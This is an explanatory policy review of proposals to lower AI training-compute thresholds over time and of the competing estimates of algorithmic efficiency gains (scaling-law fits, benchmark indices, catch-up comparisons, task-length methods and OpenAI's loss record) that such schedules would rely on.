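Scher and colleagues defend falling thresholds mainly by describing what would happen without them. They assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. The chip clusters that inspectors have to watch would shrink at the same pace, until ordinary home computers could train dangerous models. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. At that rate, a ban threshold that started at 10^24 FLOP would fall to 10^22, where the draft now allows unmonitored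 training, in about 4.2 years.

Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual pace. An index could record such a jump only after the discovery, and the threshold would be about seven times too high until the next cut. Scher and colleagues also worry that approaches to AI outside deep learning might need so little compute that no practical threshold would catch them.

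Freezing research also makes FLOP a better guide to ability. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute admits that its thresholds are still a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement begins, and that secret research afterward won't make 10^22 FLOP enough.

The freeze would begin only with the agreement, which MIRI expected to take one or two years. With algorithmic progress of 3× a year, a 10^24 FLOP run could by then produce a model as capable as one that previously took 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about the size of the DeepSeek and OpenAI models that the ban was meant to exclude. MIRI thought that recent progress was much faster than that. If so, the margin below those models would disappear before the treaty took effect, and the negotiators would need a new estimate of A(t) to set the opening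 numbers, even if the freeze then worked perfectly.

Barnett (2025), also of MIRI, points out that researchers need compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms, so limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress without any ban on research. If so, the freeze may not need to be very strict, and a schedule based on past progress could lower the threshold too fast once a low ceiling on compute was in force.

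The drawbacks are serious, and Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea". The world would give up benefits from more capable AI, and companies and investors would lose money. Inspections could expose sensitive information, and governments could misuse the power to monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues hope to leave almost everything outside AI unrestricted, but expect that the restrictions within AI may have to be fairly broad.

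Restrictions on research are also harder to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but they would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. That small number was more reassuring when people did nearly all the research, but AI now does some of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute itself warns that the restrictions would be harder to verify if AI systems that can do AI research became widespread, and McCandlish expects AI to take over more of the work on algorithms.

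The case for freezing doesn't require perfect enforcement, though. If restrictions slowed efficiency gains from 3× to 1.2× a year, the threshold would take about 12.6 years to fall tenfold instead of 2.1. Governments would have far longer before the threshold fell to the level of hardware they cannot monitor. But they would still have to lower it, and the draft relies on agreement between Washington and Beijing to do that.

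### The AI Futures Project's plans

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its detailed scenarios of AI development, published several plans in 2026 for slowing AI down. None of the plans uses a falling FLOP ceiling as a main measure.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July, describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public. Publishing the research is meant to slow algorithmic progress without banning work on it, because companies that can't keep a better algorithm to themselves have less reason to race for one. According to a summary by Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, countries in the scenario use tradable limits on compute to cap growth at one doubling a year, so the limit rises at a set rate rather than falling.

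In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for the United States:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models;
- minimum shares of each company's compute for serving customers (perhaps 70%) and for safety work done in the open (perhaps 25%);
- a rule that companies may automate AI research only with older models, for example ones that finished training at least nine months earlier;
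- a maximum level of risk, with outside assessors judging whether a company exceeds it.

The government would adjust the minimum shares using a measure of frontier ability such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. This is the closest thing to an indexed threshold in the group's plans, but it would change how companies divide their compute, not how large a single training run may be. The plans include no formula for the adjustment.

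Larsen and Dean (2026) developed the idea in November in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Under their proposal, companies would spend at most 15% of their compute on research that makes AI more capable, and independent auditors would check that they comply. They roughly estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. If Barnett is right that better algorithms depend on experiments, a cap like this slows A(t) as well as the growth of training runs. It could do so without anyone having to measure A(t) or decide which ideas to ban.

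OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree not to go beyond certain levels of perplexity and other measures until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. More efficient algorithms let developers reach a given perplexity with less compute. The largest training run allowed under a minimum perplexity would therefore shrink as methods improve, without anyone having to convert the limit into FLOP or revise it.

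In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think such a limit would help, but less than other ways of slowing AI. Pachocki had already noted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements made after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues add that companies could game the limit by building very capable models that score badly on the chosen measure. Nobody can measure a model's perplexity until at least part of its training is done, whereas a regulator can estimate the number of operations before training or count them during it.

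## How is algorithmic progress measured?

Researchers cannot directly observe A(t), the efficiency of training methods. They know how well models perform and roughly how much compute went into them, and they attribute any improvement that the extra compute does not explain to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that additional workers and machines do not explain. A residual includes the effects of everything that was not measured separately, such as better training data, as well as any error in estimating how much compute helps.

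### Early estimates from image recognition

For many years, researchers tested image recognition models on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented popular open-source models released after AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012, and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's performance. By 2019, the most efficient model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, according to the summary in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024). Over seven years, that is an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year, or a halving of the compute needed about every 15 months. Hernandez and Brown found faster progress in translation, where a 2017 model matched one from 2014 with 61 times less compute, a gain of about 3.9× a year.

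Retraining gives a clean comparison because the performance target is fixed and the compute is known. Researchers can afford it only when the target is old and takes little compute to reach.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) instead fitted a statistical model to existing image-recognition results to estimate how much of the improvement came from compute, data and algorithms. They attributed between 25% and 70% of it to better algorithms. They also estimated that algorithmic advances halved the compute needed for a given level of performance every nine months, a reduction of about 2.5× a year.

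### Fitting a scaling law to language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it trained on:

L = L0 + p/N^α + q/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. L0 is the loss that would remain however large the model and the data became, and p, q, α and β are constants. Raising N or D reduces the loss, with diminishing returns.

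This formula has no place for better methods. To make one, they multiply N and D by factors that grow with time t, measured in years:

L = L0 + p/(N × e^(ut))^α + q/(D × e^(vt))^β

If u is 0.35, a model built a year later performs like one about 1.4 times its size. The rate v does the same for data. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so effective compute grows at the two rates combined. This gives the A(t) and the halving time h that a falling threshold needs:

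A(t) = e^((u + v)t)

h = ln 2 / (u + v)

For example, if better methods double the effective size of a model every 24 months and the effective amount of data every 13 months, effective compute grows by 1/24 + 1/13, or about 0.119, doublings a month. It therefore doubles about every 8.4 months, which is the value of h.

To estimate u and v, they collected over 400 models with scores on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. About 231 of the models, from 2012 to 2023, had all the information the equation needs. They used no more than three models from any one paper, so that near-identical models could not dominate. They tried about 90 versions of the equation, testing each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version omits L0, which they could not estimate precisely from their data, and lets p and q differ between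 the collections of text.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to 2.7× a year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. The often-quoted "3× a year" is this result rounded, and the range of 2–6× in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) appears to be its interval.

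The interval is wide partly because there is little data from before 2017 and researchers did not all run the tests the same way. A more fundamental problem is that developers adopted better methods and bigger training runs at the same time, so two fits can match the data about equally well while one attributes more of the progress to compute and the other more to algorithms.

This interval depends on the preferred equation being correct. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues pooled their ten best versions, the median barely changed (7.8 months), but the 95% range widened to 1.5–17.6 months, or 1.6× to 256× a year. The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* keeps the estimate of eight months and gives a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months, or about 1.5× to 64× a year.

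The more awkward limitation for a yearly index is that the equation assumes a single constant rate of progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues checked for a one-time change of pace by splitting the data at different years. Only the split at 2017 showed a pronounced difference, and they warn that the test was too weak to rule out smaller changes. They also say the approach cannot give reliable figures for short periods. It can therefore support an estimate for a decade but not for the most recent year.

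Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the estimate implies that better methods had the same effect as using about 22,000 times as much compute. But no gain in the dataset reaches even 10,000×, and in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than 100× at small scales.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used the same data to estimate how much more compute an older design would need to match the transformer. They added a term to the equation for models that use the transformer, then calculated how much extra compute would offset its effect. Their estimate was 7.2×, with a 95% interval of 3.3× to 45.7×. MIRI cites the 7.2× figure in defence of its research ban.

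### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Error in predicting Wikipedia text is only loosely related to what legislators worry about, and the 2024 estimate leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. Benchmarks in mathematics, science or programming are more closely related, but they are useful only for a short time, because early models score near zero on a hard benchmark and the best models score near 100% a year or two later.

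Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by joining 38 benchmarks into one long scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach. They assume that each model has a single level of ability, that each benchmark has a single level of difficulty, and that the score depends on the gap:

score = σ(s × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope s is 1, a model one unit better scores about 73%, and a model three units better scores about 95%. Each benchmark has its own slope, which is steep if its questions are about equally hard.

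The dataset contained 1,324 scores from 179 models, and a computer searched for the model abilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them. This method doesn't require a score for every model on every benchmark. An old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common, but models from the years between link them if enough of the benchmarks overlap. The analysis therefore excluded any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

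The scale has no natural zero or unit, so it is fixed by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best available models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

That improvement comes from compute and better methods together. To separate them, Ho, Denain and colleagues use a second equation:

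ability = k × ln F + b

F is the training compute in FLOP, k is how much ability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from families of models that a developer trained in several sizes with the same methods and data. Within a family b is constant, so differences in ability must come from compute. The three families with enough data were Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k is 0.168, so doubling the compute adds about 0.12 units of ability.

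With k in hand, they calculate b for every other model and see how fast it rises. Among the most capable models, leaving out those distilled from larger ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. Both kinds of progress follow from that number:

- At fixed compute, ability rises by as much as b does, about 0.3 units a year. Better methods alone would take about three and a half years to cover the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.
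- At fixed ability, ln F has to fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77 a year. The compute needed therefore shrinks by a factor of e^1.77, roughly 6× a year, which is a halving time of a little under five months.

Setting a threshold in FLOP requires the fixed-ability figure, which is less certain than the gain at fixed compute because calculating it involves dividing by k and then taking an exponential. Using Llama 2 alone, k is 0.20 and the compute needed for a fixed ability falls 4× a year; using Llama 3.1 alone, k is 0.12 and it falls 20× a year. Across the three model families, the confidence intervals run from 1× to 50× a year, while the gain at fixed compute stays between about 0.1 and 0.5 units. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 value but had no strong reason to exclude it.

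They also estimated k from all models at once, instead of within families, which gives only 2.7× a year (95% interval 1.1× to 6.5×). That is probably too low, because newer models have both more compute and better methods, so the estimate attributes some of the methods' effect to compute. A simple regression of ability on compute and release date gives 20× (7× to 40×). Tracking the models with the best methods for their size, whether or not these are the most capable, gives a central estimate of 9×. The estimates therefore range from under 3× to 20×, depending on choices that a statistician could reasonably make either way.

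An official index would also have to detect when progress speeds up. In simulations with moderate noise, their method detected a doubling in the pace of improvement within two or three months. It also detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none. They recommend treating such a signal as a reason to investigate.

### Comparing models that catch up

A more direct way to measure progress at a fixed level of ability is to find the first model that reached that level, then track how the smallest amount of compute used to reach it falls over time. This measures catch-up progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried it as a check on their main result and got estimates from 2× to 400× a year depending on the level, with a median of about 10×. They considered the method unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth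 of the compute. Treating that fivefold drop in a month as a trend gives 5^12, or about 240 million times, a year.

Aaron Scher of MIRI used this comparison as the main method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher prefers it to a calculation that depends on three families of Llama models. The paper measures ability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks, and takes most of its compute figures from Epoch AI's estimates. It covers models from March 2023 to September 2025.

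Scher sets ability levels every 5 points from 5 to 65. For each level, Scher lists the first model to reach it, then adds each later model that reached it with less compute than any model already listed. Scher then plots the logarithm of compute against release date and fits a straight line, whose slope is the yearly rate of progress at that level.

| Ability level (index points) | Models on the list | Yearly fall in compute | Scher's weight |
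|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 9× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 17× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 2× | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 6× | 0 |

The 60× figure is a rounded weighted average of the slopes, which comes to 57× a year, or a halving time of about two months. The median slope is 16× a year, or a halving time of about three months. The difference comes largely from the 45-point row. The first model listed there is Grok 3, followed about a week later by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimates used far less compute. Scher agrees that the field did not improve tenfold in that week. Without that row, the same weights give an average of about 25× a year.

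One LessWrong reader argued that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute. Scher removed both models and reran the analysis. The weighted average fell to 44×, while the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew the claim but still preferred the median. The three-month halving time implied by the median therefore has better support than the headline number.

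Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, outperformed it with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That elevenfold saving is equivalent to about 47× a year. However, the newer model is a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. It produced about 60 million tokens of output on the index, against 8.5 million for the older one, so some of the saving in training is offset by extra compute each time someone uses the model.

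The critic also thought the estimates were too high because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks and because benchmark questions leak into training data over time. Missing data could bias the estimates in either direction. Few companies publish their compute, so the true first model at a given level may be absent from the list. Because the method always picks the model with the least compute, one compute estimate that is too low can determine the whole trend. Early versions of the analysis gave about 200× because of two such errors in the database.

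Scher expected about 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×, and does not treat the 60× figure as a forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, Scher predicted that a year after its release some model would reach 65 points with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The critic, who had disagreed with Scher at length about the method, made a similar guess of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 13× less than DeepSeek used.

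### Working backwards from task length

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can finish. It uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

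They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute. Its growth rate is then

growth of horizon = ε × (growth of compute + growth of A)

where ε, the elasticity, is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. Rearranging gives

growth of A = (growth of horizon / ε) − growth of compute

This example uses rounded inputs and expresses growth rates in natural logarithms. Doubling every seven months is a rate of about 1.19 a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454, and dividing 1.19 by that gives about 2.62. Training compute grew roughly fourfold a year, a rate of 1.39. Subtracting this leaves 1.23 for algorithms, or about 3.4× a year. With the actual data, Whitfill and colleagues get 1.265, or about 3.5× a year. The 95% interval for the rate is 0.667 to 3.614, which corresponds to 1.9× to 37× a year.

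This figure has the advantage of covering gains from later stages of training, measured on work that people are paid to do. It is also close to the 2.7× from scaling laws, but that agreement depends on ε, which was estimated from only two families of models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The time horizons for the Qwen models were inferred from benchmark scores. Those for the Llama models were measured directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. With the rounded inputs above, an ε of 0.40 would give 4.9× a year, and an ε of 0.55 would give 2.2×.

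The result depends just as much on how fast the time horizon grows, and that growth has sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, puts the doubling time for models since 2024 at about three and a half months. With everything else the same, the formula then gives about 47× a year, close to Scher's figure and above the top of the published interval. This result is more a reason for caution about the formula than an estimate of progress. The faster trend coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, and the old ε may not apply to them because neither Qwen 2.5 nor Llama 3.1 is a reasoning model.

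Whether a speed-up appears also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on other measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but none on WeirdML V2, where a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

### Ho's 2026 review and newer evidence

In February 2026, Anson Ho, the lead researcher on both the scaling-law and the benchmark estimates, reviewed the field in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about 10× a year when later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This is a judgement based on existing studies, not a new measurement. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says the guess might change from day to day.

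Ho criticizes the 2024 paper in particular for assuming that all developers have equally good methods at any given moment, which is untrue. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one. None of the studies fully captures progress in post-training, because developers publish little about the compute they spend on it. Ho still trusts the broad conclusion that algorithmic efficiency improves several-fold a year, because quite different approaches support it. A simple comparison also supports it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which works out to an improvement of between 2× and 5× a year.

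A 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, also estimated algorithmic progress by tracking the price of reaching a given benchmark score. After limiting the data to open models and dividing out the falling price of hardware, they put algorithmic progress at around 3× a year. However, this figure is based on the cost of running models, and a training threshold would have to be based on the cost of training them.

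Controlled experiments could replace some of the statistics. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026, uses one public training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. The experimenters trained models on combinations of the two to see how a 2025 recipe performs with 2019 data, and the reverse. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* draws on a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips as fast as possible. Every record is fully documented, unlike frontier models. But the contest cannot show gains that appear only in larger models, and the Patel experiments stop at 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the American threshold.

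The newest data come from developers. In December 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, following OpenAI's, but A(t) can't be calculated from either curve without knowing the compute used for each model. For example, Cotra and Denain describe a sharp drop in OpenAI's loss. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, so that two years of accumulated research and extra compute took effect at once. If so, a regulator would be badly wrong to treat the drop as a new rate of algorithmic progress. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the compute for each of the 13 models.

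Policy papers have started to report the whole range of results. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3× to 60× a year, citing Ho and Scher. In the table below, some intervals are statistical confidence intervals, some reflect one person's judgement, and Scher's 2× to 30,000× runs from the lowest slope to the highest.

| Source | Method | Period | Quantity measured | Yearly factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
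| Hernandez and Brown | Retraining published models | 2012–2019 | Compute to match AlexNet on ImageNet | 1.7× | None |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Statistical fit | Up to 2022 | Compute for a given ImageNet performance | 2.5× | 25–70% of gains due to algorithms |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Scaling-law fit | 2012–2023 | Pretraining compute for a given loss | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%); conference version 1.5× to 64× (90%) |
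| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark scale | 2023–2025 | Compute for a given ability | 6× | 1× to 50× (95% intervals across three families) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark scale | 2023–2025 | Ability at given compute | +0.3 units | +0.1 to +0.5 units |
| Scher | Catch-up comparison | 2023–2025 | Least compute to reach an index score | 57× (weighted mean), 16× (median) | 2× to 30,000× across levels |
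| Scher | Overall judgement | Year from December 2025 | Catch-up progress | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Task length | 2019–2025 | Growth in time horizon that compute does not explain | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× (95%) |
| Epoch AI (Ho) | Review and judgement | As of February 2026 | Compute for a given ability, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

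## Why do the estimates disagree, and which should anchor a threshold?

Estimates of algorithmic progress would disagree even with perfect data, because researchers have measured different things. Some hold prediction error constant, while others hold a test score constant. Some compare the best developers of one year with the best of the next, while others look for the least compute needed to match an older model. The training runs they study range from under 10^17 FLOP to over 10^25.

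*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that do roughly agree: a halving time of 8 months from the scaling-law result, 6 months from a 2025 guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 7½ months from the 3× a year that Gundlach and colleagues derived from falling prices. But the first holds loss constant and the last uses the cost of running a model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems about the compute needed to train a model of fixed ability.

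The choice between measuring loss and measuring ability already matters. In May 2025, *What's going on with AI progress and trends* put recent progress at about 4.5× a year on useful tasks such as autonomous software engineering, and somewhat below 3× on loss alone. Developers had shifted their effort from reducing loss to reinforcement learning and better data. After three years, a threshold would fall to about 1/91 of its starting value at 4.5× a year, and to 1/27 at 3× a year.

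### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000× gain that the scaling-law estimate implies. An innovation's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for the same result. They treat this gain as a function f(C) of training compute instead of a single number, so a model trained with the innovation on C/f(C) FLOP matches one trained without it on C FLOP. One number is enough if f is the same at every C, but if f rises with C, developers with bigger runs benefit more from the innovation.

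They began with ablation experiments, in which researchers swap out one part of a working system and see how much worse it gets. They took a small transformer and varied its activation function, its method of encoding word order, its normalization, its learning-rate schedule and its optimizer. Then they measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

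The experiments also compared the finished transformer with an LSTM, the usual design for language models before 2017. Multiplying the individual savings predicts a gain of 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×, so the improvements partly overlap. Multiplying 7.9× by other papers' estimates for mixture-of-experts designs (2×), better data (3×) and better ways of splitting up text (1.6×) gives a total of about 76×, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000×.

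The scaling experiments suggest that the rest came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which saved a larger proportion of compute at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of model at many sizes, all under 30 million parameters. The part of the loss that training can remove fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the modern transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute. An LSTM therefore needs about 24 times more compute to get the same proportional improvement that a transformer gets from ten times more. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2017 models gives a ratio of about 77. A "retro" transformer without the later improvements had nearly the same exponent as the modern one (−0.089), so those improvements saved about the same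 proportion of compute at every size tested.

One other change depended on scale. Advice from 2020 was to spend most extra compute on larger models, but a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla found that developers should increase the model and its training data together. For a 2023 run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the extrapolated gains are:

- 352× from replacing LSTMs with transformers;
- 3.7× from the Chinchilla rebalancing;
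- 2.6× from everything else.

Together, the changes come to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the two that depend on size account for 88% of the total.

Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's February review, objects that this extrapolates the experiments by five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total to anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, though the yearly range is only 1.8× to 2.6×, which is narrow for this field. A more serious problem is that the experiments did not vary the data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that between 2019 and 2025 better public data reduced the compute needed by 12× at 10^19 FLOP, and better public training recipes by only 3.7×. Ho also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better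 data than by gains from scale.

Still, the finding means that a regulator could lower a threshold by the wrong amount. Gundlach and colleagues' formula for the Chinchilla gain, extended well beyond the runs they tested, gives about 18× for a run of 10^24 FLOP and 130× for a run of 10^26. Suppose the threshold had already fallen to 10^24 when developers adopted Chinchilla scaling, and the regulator measured the gain on frontier runs of 10^26. The regulator would divide the threshold by 130, although runs at the threshold had gained only 18×, and so set it about seven times too low. A regulator who relied on experiments at 10^19 FLOP could instead lower the threshold too little.

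Estimates also depend on the compute scale at which developers measure their own progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the newer model, the company can report a gain of about 3.3×. If it instead tests the 2026 methods at 10^25 FLOP, it may find that the 2025 methods need only 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a gain of 2.5×. Davidson suspects that rumours of "10× a year" come from the first calculation.

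Davidson thinks the difference is small for companies that compare methods every few months, because their compute grows little in between. A threshold is a harder case, because it falls while the largest runs may be growing. If the threshold falls 3× a year and frontier compute grows 4× a year, the ratio between them grows 144-fold in two years.

The choice of reference method can even make algorithms appear to improve when they haven't. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models that all use the same mixture-of-experts transformer. The models' efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, which fall further behind as training runs get bigger, but stays at a constant 2× when measured against ordinary transformers. A regulator who used the LSTM figure would cut the threshold more than elevenfold in five years, even though the algorithm hadn't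 changed. Regulators should therefore measure progress against the methods in use when the law took effect, at the compute levels the threshold covers.

### Catching up with an old model or building a new one

Catch-up progress is the reduction in compute needed to match abilities that an earlier model has already reached. Frontier progress is the reduction in compute needed to build the most capable model, compared with building the same model using last year's methods. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a median catch-up rate of 16× a year, while most estimates based on loss or on the leading models lie between about 2× and 6×.

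There are good reasons to expect catching up to be faster. The first developer to reach an ability may use inefficient methods and a lot of compute, as xAI apparently did with Grok 3. Later developers know that the goal is reachable and can copy what worked, sometimes by training on the outputs of a stronger model. They can also aim for a narrower target, such as good scores on known tests. There are usually many later developers, and only the most efficient one counts.

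Catch-up progress is the relevant kind for a threshold meant to track a fixed danger. Ho gives the example of a model good enough to help novices develop biological weapons. Once such a model exists, a regulator needs to know how little compute anyone else needs to build another, rather than how efficiently the leading developer is building something far more capable. Frontier progress is relevant to other aims, such as limiting how fast the most capable models improve.

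The choice of estimate makes a large difference to the threshold. After two years, a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP falls to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP if algorithmic progress is measured at 3× a year, and to about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP if it is measured at 16×.

A small model trained with less compute may match a larger one only on tests. If it equals the larger model in school mathematics but knows far less about virology, the compute it saved is no reason to lower a threshold aimed at biological weapons. This is a reason to measure catch-up progress on dangerous abilities, and to give less weight to rates from general benchmarks until someone has done so. The frontier rate has the same weakness when researchers estimate it from those benchmarks, so this problem is not a reason to use it instead.

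Catch-up progress also depends on developers having an existing model to copy or a stronger one to learn from. Developers had neither for the abilities of a 10^26 FLOP model when the Biden administration chose that threshold, because nobody had trained one. In that situation the frontier rate is the better guide. Once some model reaches a given ability, the compute needed to reproduce it may start falling much faster. A treaty that bans models more capable than any in existence could therefore begin with a slow schedule, but it would need a faster one if somebody broke the ban.

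### OpenAI's loss record

An accurate estimate of the rate may be out of date within a year. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's loss record partly to persuade other developers to adopt loss as a common measure. Cotra and Denain, who exclude OpenAI's latest internal model from their calculation, date the sevenfold speed-up in that record to February 2026.

Before the break, loss hardly changed. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses. Yet OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an early reasoning model. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Lorica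 credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. An index based on loss would have missed most of this progress.

Loss and capability then diverged in the other direction. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two capability measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and MCI, did not. METR's researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how much they gain from producing more output before they answer, but the note proposing this had less review than METR's usual research.

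A fall in loss is also hard to convert into compute. Let R be the part of the loss that more training could still remove, and suppose it shrinks in proportion to C^−α. A fall of Δ in the loss is then worth

(R / (R − Δ))^(1/α)

in effective compute. As an illustration, take α = 0.093 from the small transformers of Gundlach and colleagues. If R is 1, the old yearly fall of 0.022 is worth about 1.3× and the new fall of 0.156 about 6×. If R is 0.5, the new fall is worth about 56×. These figures include the effect of bigger training runs. If OpenAI's training compute also grew fourfold in the year, better methods account for only about 1.6× in the first case and 14× in the second. To show which is closer, OpenAI would have to publish a scaling curve for its code as well as the compute behind each model.

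It would be a bad mistake to speed up a schedule sevenfold because loss is falling seven times faster. Speeding up 3× a year sevenfold on a logarithmic scale gives 3^7, or almost 2,200× a year, and no other evidence supports a rate close to that.

The break may have a simpler cause. gw suggests that delayed research took effect all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave this some support when he described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as bringing together two years of work. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-4o splits text differently from GPT-4, which may affect the comparison. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, though OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

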